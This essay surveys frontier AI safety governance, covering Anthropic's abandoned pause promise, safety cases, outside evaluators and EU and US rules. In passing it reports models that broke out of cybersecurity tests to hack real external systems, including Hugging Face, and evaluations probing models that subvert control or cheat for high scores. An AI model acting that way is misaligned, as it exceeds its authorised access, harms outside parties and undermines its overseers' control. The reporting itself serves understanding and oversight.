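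He is less sure about security. Because of the promise, Anthropic put effort into limiting how much data could leave its network. This makes it harder to steal a large file of weights, but may have taken effort away from ordinary precautions that protect against many kinds of attack. He is also unsure that the filters were worth all the effort Anthropic put into them. His judgement that Anthropic wouldn't have built such strong filters without the policy is informed, but nobody can test it, because we can't observe what the company would have done without the promise.

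Anthropic also lists what went wrong. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would create public agreement that AI had become dangerous and let it persuade governments and rivals to act. Instead, its test results were ambiguous, enough to justify its own precautions but not to convince anyone else. The US government moved slowly and prioritized competitiveness. The higher safety levels might also have required safeguards that no company can build alone. RAND says its highest level of security, which is meant to protect against the most capable states, is "currently not possible".

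Karnofsky concludes that a promise motivates people best when the target is ambitious but achievable. Strong filters were such a target, but when staff tried to prepare for ASL-4, they could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope they wouldn't need the full standard soon.

### The price of declaring a threshold crossed

The heavier the penalty for crossing a threshold, the more a company wants to find that its model hasn't crossed it. Karnofsky felt this pressure at Anthropic, and Williams and Freund report it as one of the company's main reasons for the change.

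The rule for unsettled cases, that a company should act once the probability of danger exceeds c ÷ (c + m), shows how the pressure arises. Suppose that missing a real danger (m) costs 50. Needless filters (c) cost 1, but a needless long pause costs 150, since rivals would take the company's customers and staff (these numbers are invented):

Filters: 1 ÷ (1 + 50) ≈ 2%

Pause: 150 ÷ (150 + 50) = 75%

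Under Anthropic's old policy, the company had to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. Suppose that meant any model with more than a 5% probability of being dangerous. For filters, the policy and the company's own interests nearly agree, but for a pause, they conflict whenever the probability is between 5% and 75%. A manager who thinks the probability is 30% believes that pausing would be a mistake, but the policy requires it. The manager can publicly break the promise, or reexamine the evidence and decide that the probability is 4%. The second option attracts much less attention and doesn't require anyone to lie, because the assessment is subjective.

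There is no public evidence that Anthropic gave in to this pressure, and its February admission about Opus 4.6 was candid. Karnofsky's solution was to remove the penalty, so that a Risk Report could call a model dangerous without automatically stopping the company. This should make the reports more honest, but an honest report may now change nothing. Williams and Freund doubt that a published finding of unacceptable risk would alarm people as much as a pause would.

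Another solution, besides removing the penalty, is to have an outside body judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, since a pause wouldn't hurt that body. A company could also replace one severe consequence with several smaller ones, so that admitting a 30% chance of danger leads to tighter access rather than a full stop. Even then, the wording of a threshold can change for other reasons. Under version 3.0, crossing the novel-weapons threshold would have required little more than wider filters and some advice to policymakers, yet Anthropic revised the threshold within three months.

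### Is it pointless to pause alone?

Anthropic's official reason for dropping the promise is a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice leaves all of them worse off. Take two companies that can each pause or proceed. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, with higher numbers being better:

| | B pauses | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
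| **A proceeds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B pauses, company A gets 4 by proceeding and 3 by pausing. If B proceeds, A gets 1 by proceeding and 0 by pausing. So A does better by proceeding either way, and so does B. They both proceed and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. A company that promises to pause regardless of what the other does just gets 0 instead of 1, because the other still does better by proceeding.

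This reasoning assumes that A's choice has no effect on B's. Let q be the chance that B pauses if A pauses, and r the chance that B pauses if A proceeds. A's expected payoffs are then:

Pause: 3 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 3q

Proceed: 4 × r + 1 × (1 − r) = 1 + 3r

Pausing is better when 3q > 1 + 3r, or q − r > 1/3. A should therefore pause first if doing so would raise the chance that B pauses by more than about 33 percentage points. Getting every rival to follow is much harder when there are four. If each had an independent 70% chance of following, all four would follow only 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

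Anthropic's record shows that it does influence rivals, at least when its practices are easy to copy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, describes one way this happens. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become "much more interested" in it. This may well spread filters and published policies, but a long pause would require a far greater sacrifice from a rival than either.

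Karnofsky expects that a pause by Anthropic alone would backfire, because rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire, while Anthropic, unable to prove that its models were dangerous, would look alarmist. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal and could have prompted action on the collective problem. Neither side has much evidence. OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training in August 2026 was too short to settle the matter. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes Anthropic's delay of its latest model in November as a pause in general releases. That delay is too recent to show how rivals will respond, and holding back a release is a smaller sacrifice than halting development.

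The payoffs may also be wrong. A company that proceeds alone might cause a catastrophe that kills its own staff and customers, so perhaps that outcome is worth 2 and not 4. A then does best by doing what its rival does, whether that is pausing or proceeding. Two such companies would both pause without being forced to if each were confident that the other would, and inspections could give them that confidence.

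Karnofsky thinks the table is wrong in a less hopeful way. He doesn't believe the companies are in this kind of dilemma, because some that are slightly behind would see a leader's pause as an opportunity. Such a company might rate a joint pause at 0.5, since it would be stuck in second place. It would then prefer that everyone proceed, so it wouldn't join any voluntary agreement to pause.

The table also shows only what companies gain, but Anthropic argues that the public would be less safe if it alone stopped, partly because it could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. However, every developer that continues adds its own risk and puts pressure on the others. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Anthropic's case for continuing therefore depends on its good influence outweighing the added risk and pressure, which a company is poorly placed to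 judge about itself.

### Escape clauses

Anthropic's promise always had an exception. The 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. The exception was broader from the second version onward. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the total risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

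OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar clause with stricter conditions. The company may relax its safeguards only after confirming that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable ones. It must also announce the change, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival.

Williams and Freund point out that a company that wanted to use one of these clauses would have a motive to argue that its own model added little risk, whether or not this was true. And if each company relaxes its safeguards because the other has, both can end up with weak ones while following their policies, although OpenAI's last condition would slow the decline.

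Anthropic never used its clause. It acknowledged in version 3.0 of its policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and rewrote the policy in advance. Karnofsky worried that using the clause at the last minute would teach other companies to scrap promises as soon as they became inconvenient.

The rewrite reversed the default. Under version 2.2, Anthropic started with strict requirements and could relax them if it knew that a rival was careless. Under version 3.0, it starts with looser requirements and tightens them if it knows that its rivals are careful or far behind. The two policies can lead to the same result when everyone knows what the rivals are doing. Usually nobody does, and in that case only the old policy kept the safeguards strict. Mowshowitz adds that the old clause applied when somebody else crossed a threshold first, so Anthropic's own contribution to the danger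 was small, whereas now the company may cross first.

### The people who relied on the promise

Many people had believed that Anthropic would pause, and some employees had encouraged that belief. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would stop. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. The safeguards he cited included a commitment that, by the time the company reached ASL-3, it would define the conditions for halting after that. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company.

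The governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that this impression helped Anthropic dismiss critics and recruit people who cared about safety. He says it also helped the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. If he's right about regulation, the promise did harm even before Anthropic dropped it.

Hubinger maintains that he had only said where the lines were, not that they would never move. Drake Thomas, another employee, accepted that much of the original text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound far firmer than they were, and said that he was among those who had shown poor judgement. He also thought the new policy was better. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied that the new policy was a U-turn and said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models.

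Mowshowitz and Habryka don't think that Anthropic should have paused merely because it had said it would. Mowshowitz is glad that the company admitted the change early. But he argues that people's anger at a broken promise was the only thing enforcing it, so Anthropic can't reasonably treat that anger as proof that promises are a bad idea. He suggests that the company now describe its plans as intentions. He also promised that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, he would say publicly that he was wrong. A six-week delay to one model probably doesn't meet that condition.

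Williams and Freund, who wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI but gave their own views, disliked the change at first and then warmed to it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They think Anthropic could have promised more that didn't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or a board vote before it deploys a very capable model. They also argue that if the real problem is collective action, the company should be campaigning much harder for regulation.

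Criticism grew as the company prepared to go public. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its main charge, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026), was that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, which is evidence of widespread distrust of the company but not of whether pausing alone would have made anyone safer.

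In his essay that month, Amodei defended the company's strategy while admitting many mistakes. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. He now wants legislation to slow the most advanced work, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. His call for legislation partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint about regulation, but it doesn't restore a stated point at which Anthropic would stop on its own.

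### Was the problem the thresholds or the promise?

If a law had bound every frontier company to the thresholds in version 2.2, no company would have had to fear that its rivals would carry on while it paused, and none could have rewritten them. But the tests would have been just as ambiguous, and every company would still have had a strong motive to find that its model was below the thresholds. If no company could build the required security, the law would have stopped all of them, perhaps for years. Legislators might want that outcome, but they would need to understand it before passing such a law.

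Suppose instead that the promise had stayed voluntary but the thresholds had been perfectly measurable. Anthropic couldn't have persuaded itself that a model was below a threshold when it wasn't. It might also have had the clear public evidence of danger that it wanted to show governments. But a pause would have hurt the company just as much, and it could still have abandoned the promise by changing the policy before reaching the threshold, as it did in February 2026.

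The thresholds did work once, in May 2025. Anthropic couldn't tell whether Claude Opus 4 was dangerous, its policy required it to assume the model was, and it had safeguards ready that were practical to use. The biological threshold was no clearer than the ones that came later, but it worked because the policy had a rule for doubtful cases and the company was willing to do what the rule required.

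## Can expert judgement and a reasoned case replace a fixed line?

Instead of fixing a line in advance, a company can have experts weigh all the evidence about each model and write down why deploying it is acceptable. Other industries made a similar shift after trying fixed rules. Engineers in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to show that a system was safe by following specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system, and safety cases emerged as the alternative (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024).

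Expert judgement has a similar appeal for frontier AI, because an expert who notices a danger can take it into account even if nobody foresaw it when writing the rules. How well this works depends largely on who the experts are and who can overrule them.

### Who decides at each company

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews whether a model's safeguards are good enough. It can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

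The leadership also controls how the experts are organised. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and told TNW that its research leaders for cyber, biology and self-improvement all report to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

Google DeepMind requires a corporate governance body to approve a safety case before the general release of a model that crosses one of its thresholds. The company's 2025 framework named several such bodies, all inside Google, including an AGI Safety Council and a Trust & Compliance Council.

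Anthropic's own specialists draft the assessment, colleagues criticise it, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report breaches anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to that officer. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

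### How to build a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: an objective that states what "safe enough" means, a scope that states the conditions under which the case holds, the evidence, and an argument that connects the evidence to the objective. The developer starts by assuming the system is unsafe and has to show otherwise. Someone else reviews the case before it reaches the people who decide.

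The biology model from earlier can serve as an example (the numbers are again invented). The scope is one year of online access to the tested version, with its filters on. The objective is to add less than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills over 1,000 people. The company makes three claims, and a reviewer tries to refute each one:

| Claim | Evidence | Attempt to refute it |
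|---|---|---|
| At most 30 groups a year will make a serious attempt | Police and intelligence assessments | Could the model itself attract new groups? |
| The model raises each group's chance of success by at most 5 in a million | A laboratory trial with novices, plus expert estimates | Did the novices get the best out of the model? |
| The filters stop at least half of the groups | Skilled testers' attempts to get past them | Could one group pass a working method to the others? |

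If all three claims hold, the model meets the objective:

30 × 0.000005 × 0.5 = 0.000075, or 0.75 in 10,000

Now suppose the reviewer finds a way past the filters that is easy to share, and estimates that they would stop only a fifth of the groups:

30 × 0.000005 × 0.8 = 0.00012, or 1.2 in 10,000

The case fails, so the company can either repair the filters or narrow the scope to vetted laboratories and write a new case for that scope. Because each claim is explicit, the reviewer could challenge one without disputing the company's overall impression of the model.

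### Arguments for safety, from 2024 to 2026

In *Safety Cases* (March 2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sorted the possible arguments that a model is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the model can be trusted even though it could cause harm. For much more powerful systems, a developer might rely on the advice of other AI systems that have proved credible.

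Buhl and colleagues sketched a case of the first kind later that year. The developer lists dangerous capabilities, sets a limit for each, and presents test results showing that the model is below all of them. This early safety case therefore consists largely of capability thresholds, but the developer must also explain why a model below them would be safe enough. The case allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools, and for some further training, after which the developer needs a new one.

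As models have improved, it has become harder to argue that they are safe because they lack dangerous abilities. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was incapable of serious cyberattacks, so it had to argue that its safeguards would hold and that the model would behave safely.

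In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues compared AI safety cases with established safety practice and found that AI researchers had adopted the term but not much of the method. In older industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Most AI developers make the case only at the point of deployment, and their main argument is that testers haven't found a serious problem. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and tests are only one step in confirming that they are safe.

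Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to confirm a decision it has already made. In one published example, the claim that a model posed no risk of a novel cyberattack rested on test results, with no argument for why those results were enough. They also object to a proposal to turn successful arguments into hard standards, because safety cases are meant to adapt to each system. That flexibility is valuable when a regulator with its own engineers reads the case, but riskier when the company that profits from a release both writes and accepts it.

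### Why the decision is moving back into training

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. The models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had been asked to develop ways of exploiting software. OpenAI later built a test from the hardest tasks in that evaluation, with tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did.

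Anthropic had similar incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

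A safety case written for release would have come too late for incidents like these. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, but the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier. Tests before internal use can also miss failures. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model trained to work on long tasks had failed in new ways after a limited group of staff began using it. The existing tests had caught none of these failures, so the company paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

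OpenAI now requires evidence throughout training that a model's behaviour is aligned, meaning that the model does what its developers intend and accepts their oversight. It also monitors training and evaluation runs in which its stronger models use tools. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting concerning behaviour. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored activity.

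OpenAI went further on 28 September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, says OpenAI announced on the same day that it was pausing training of its latest models.

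The Chinese business journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, summarises OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. The training team writes a case explaining how it will discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it. A colleague who did not help write the case then looks for flaws in it and gives an independent view of the risk in a dissent report, to which the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any of them can veto the run. Those in charge of the run answer for the case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

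Individual vetoes make a difference only if the reviewers think independently. If three reviewers judge independently and each has an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one will spot it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). Together they would also block 27% of sound runs if each wrongly vetoed 10% (1 − 0.9³). But colleagues who read the same documents and want the same launch to succeed will tend to miss the same flaws, and if they always agree, three vetoes catch no more than one.

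The procedure answers part of Feakins and colleagues' criticism, because the argument starts during development. It also includes a fixed rule, the automatic pause, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how dangerous the model is. This is useful when experts are unavailable.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the closest thing it publishes to a safety case, though each one covers many models. For each danger, the company describes how a catastrophe could happen, what its tests found, which protections are in place and how well they work. It then estimates the remaining risk in absolute terms and explains why it thinks the benefits justify it. If the justification relies partly on rivals being just as dangerous, the company must also describe those rivals and what it has done to promote regulation.

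In each report, Anthropic must also disclose where its protections differed from those it described last time, and say whether its earlier decisions to use a model internally still look reasonable. This is good because it makes poor judgements easier to find later.

Anthropic describes its arrangement for outside review as an experiment. When it seeks a review, the reviewers get a nearly complete version of the report and have 30 days to comment publicly on its evidence, reasoning and omissions. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company also prefers not to use reviewers whose income depends entirely on AI developers, since they might hesitate to criticise one.

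In its August 2026 report, for example, Anthropic judged strong hidden abilities unlikely and listed its doubts about that conclusion. But readers can't tell from the report how much more likely such abilities would have to be before the company held a model back.

The timing is also a problem, because the safety decision is supposed to come before deployment. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each release. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but for a strong internal model it has up to 30 days after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks. By then the model may have been in use for weeks.

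### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

No written threshold required this restriction, because Anthropic's table has had no row for cyberattacks since version 3.0. The 2025 policy had no cyber threshold either, though it listed hacking as a subject for further study and mentioned tiered access as a possible response. The policy in force in April allowed the company to be more cautious than its commitments required. Anthropic based the restriction on its own assessment of what the model could do and who should have it first.

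That assessment seems to have been at least partly right. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

OpenAI also limited access to its model Astra, but it was following a rule, while the other company had acted on its own judgement. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework, which had a written cyber threshold, required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI then planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities at first.

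The Mythos decision shows what judgement can do, because a company that looked only at its table would have had no reason to hold the model back. But if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone, nobody could have shown that it had broken its policy. The company relaxed in June, when it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. No threshold in the policy specified how well those safeguards had to work against hackers, so nobody could have shown that this decision broke the policy either.

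### How good are the experts' judgements?

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have tested whether safety cases make systems safer, partly because catastrophes are too rare to count. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but they also write and review them. Expert forecasts are easier to check. The experts who predicted the results of the biology trial expected novices with AI to succeed about five times as often as they did.

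Experts can also read the same evidence differently. After the Hugging Face incident, Nolan reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that outside experts thought the models involved might have crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold, which should have required a pause in their development. In September, OpenAI said the first model it had placed at that level was Astra, which had no part in the incident. The Critical threshold has a written definition, and people may well disagree more where there isn't one.

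A useful experiment would give two separate panels the same file on a model and compare their decisions. The analysis would need to account for chance agreement, because companies approve most of their models. Two panels that each approved 90% of models at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

Companies can also be too confident in their own judgement. When OpenAI paused some training in August, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed the four break-ins. The incidents don't quite refute its argument, because the models in those tests may not have had all the guardrails Anthropic had in mind, but they do show that the protection had gaps.

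Other evidence suggests that deadlines affect what companies do with expert advice. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face incident. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

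David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his view that the problem is the company's culture rather than a missing rule. If that's right, a fixed threshold wouldn't solve it either, since the same people would interpret the tests. But an employee who objects could at least cite the threshold.

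Dissent also depends on whether people feel safe to disagree. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its work on safety cases. The company said they had broken rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press. Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and argue that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right about the cause, but either way, a colleague writing the next dissent report may be more cautious about what to include.

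### Can outsiders correct them?

When judges share an employer, the obvious remedy is to bring in outside evaluators. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them employee-like access, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The agreements include rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

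Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control, and test whether anyone monitoring a model's reasoning would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff will work on site, examining how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to earn high scores by cheating.

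These are serious investigations by credible people, but Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the access falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo's access, for example, has a defined scope, though Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Readers should therefore at least be able to tell what its staff couldn't examine.

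Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. This fits well with a safety case, where the claims are already written down. But Apollo warns that the work may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI at first dismissed several security flaws that independent researchers had found, so finding a problem is not enough to make a company correct it. Neither pilot had finished by early December, and it is too early to say whether embedded evaluators change decisions.

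### Safe enough for what?

A safety case has to end with a claim that the risk is acceptable, but no amount of evidence about a model can establish how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In one set of tests designed to get around those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of improper requests, a large improvement on Sol's 59%. It still failed to refuse about one in twelve, and OpenAI relies on classifiers and monitoring to catch the rest. Whether these measures together are sufficient depends on how much risk is acceptable, and OpenAI hasn't stated a limit.

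Even "severe harm" is ambiguous. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company's governance framework sets a far lower bar of 50 deaths or $1 billion. A convincing argument that Astra won't cause harm on the first scale might not rule out harm on the second.

Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and concedes that developers may disagree considerably about what good risk assessment looks like. This makes companies hard to compare. One company might call a case strong if the estimated yearly chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000, while another might require 1 in a million, and both could publish equally thorough documents.

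In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues treated a risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people was 1 in 10 million or more. Before the reviewer found the flaw, the risk estimate in the biology model's safety case was 0.75 in 10,000. The same estimate that met the safety case's own objective was 750 times Buhl and colleagues' threshold.

A company could set a limit on total risk before it trains a model, and wait until it has seen what the model can do before deciding how to argue that the model meets that limit. The experts could then act on a danger that no written threshold covered, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but they would still have to show that the total risk was below the original limit.

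## What do governments require before a model is released?

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has set a maximum level of catastrophic risk for releasing a frontier model. In the EU and California, companies write their own thresholds and are accountable to officials for them. The same will apply in New York from January. The US federal government relies mostly on companies' cooperation. Officials can still stop a model in some circumstances, as the US Commerce Department did in June.

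| Measure | Binding on companies? | Who chooses the limit on risk? | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | The company, subject to challenge | Not in advance, but they can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| EU Code of Practice | No, but it is the usual way to comply with the Act | The company | Only through the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | The company | No, but they can seek fines if a company breaks its own framework |
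| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | The company | No |
| Federal testing agreements | No | They contain no limit | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | The National Security Agency decides which models to examine | No |
| Export-control orders | Yes | The Commerce Department, case by case | Yes, by cutting off foreign nationals |
| Accord on Super Intelligence | No | The company | No |

### Europe: the company draws the line and must defend it

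Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. Independent experts drafted a code for the European Commission that sets out the details. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes signing the code as voluntary but the default way to show compliance. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, still has to comply with the Act by other means.

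The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory to define "systemic risk tiers". These are based on a model's capabilities, although a company may also include the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The company must justify its tiers, describe the safeguards each would require, and estimate when its models will reach the next one. It must also explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable.

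The company must then apply a safety margin in case the model's abilities improve after the tests, the testers failed to draw out its full ability, or users get around its safeguards.

Suppose the developer of the biology model draws a tier at the point where the model raises novices' success at a laboratory task by 10 percentage points. It thinks new tools could add 2 points after release and that its testers may have missed another 2. It should then act at 6 points:

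10 − 2 − 2 = 6

A model that adds 5 points passes. A model that adds 7 needs more safeguards and a new assessment, even though it is below the tier. (The numbers are invented, and the code leaves the size of the margin to the company.)

Signatories promise to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Before putting it on the market, they write a report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the decision and give the conditions under which the justification would fail. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so officials can see what the model did.

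But another developer could set its tier at 30 points, as no number in the code rules this out. The code also allows developers to estimate risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that companies choose how much risk to accept, but argues that setting criteria beforehand keeps them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release.

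A company must confirm its framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, but it may update the framework later. It could therefore loosen a tier after seeing early test results, as long as it recorded its reasons and sent the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The Office could then ask the company to explain the change.

The Office enforces the Act, not the code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and ask a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a company can release a model without waiting for approval, and these powers are much less useful once people have downloaded the model's weights.

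Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. The Office could therefore find that a company had kept to its own tiers but still broken the law because the tiers were too lenient. This is the closest thing to a public limit on risk in Europe or the United States, but companies can't look the limit up and would learn what it is when the Office rejected a company's justification.

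### California and New York: publishing a threshold

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework that describes the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it assesses models against them, and what it does to reduce the risk. When it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that American state bills set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

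California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but the developer, not the state, sets the thresholds in that framework. Suppose company A promises extra safeguards for any model that doubles novices' success at a laboratory task, and company B promises them only at a tenfold increase. If both then build a model that triples novices' success, company A must add its safeguards, while company B can legally release its model without them, even though the danger is the same.

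California's law makes companies' voluntary promises enforceable, which partly addresses the worry that they will ignore their own policies. But a strict, precise promise is easier to break than a lenient or vague one, so the threat of a fine gives companies some reason to promise less. A company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is also small, at $1 million per violation. In Europe, a company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion (3%).

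New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027. Developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and must report serious incidents within 72 hours. The bill that the legislature first passed would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but the amended law dropped the ban. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill, SB 1047, that contained a similar ban.

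Those bans would have given the states a standard for release, but hardly a measurable one, because someone would still have had to decide whether a 1-in-10,000 chance of an epidemic was unreasonable. CSIS concludes that the most demanding state proposals failed, while those close to what companies already did became law. Legislators added an outside audit requirement to SB 53 and later removed it. RAISE's audit requirement was also removed, but SB 315, a bill Illinois approved this year, makes outside audits compulsory.

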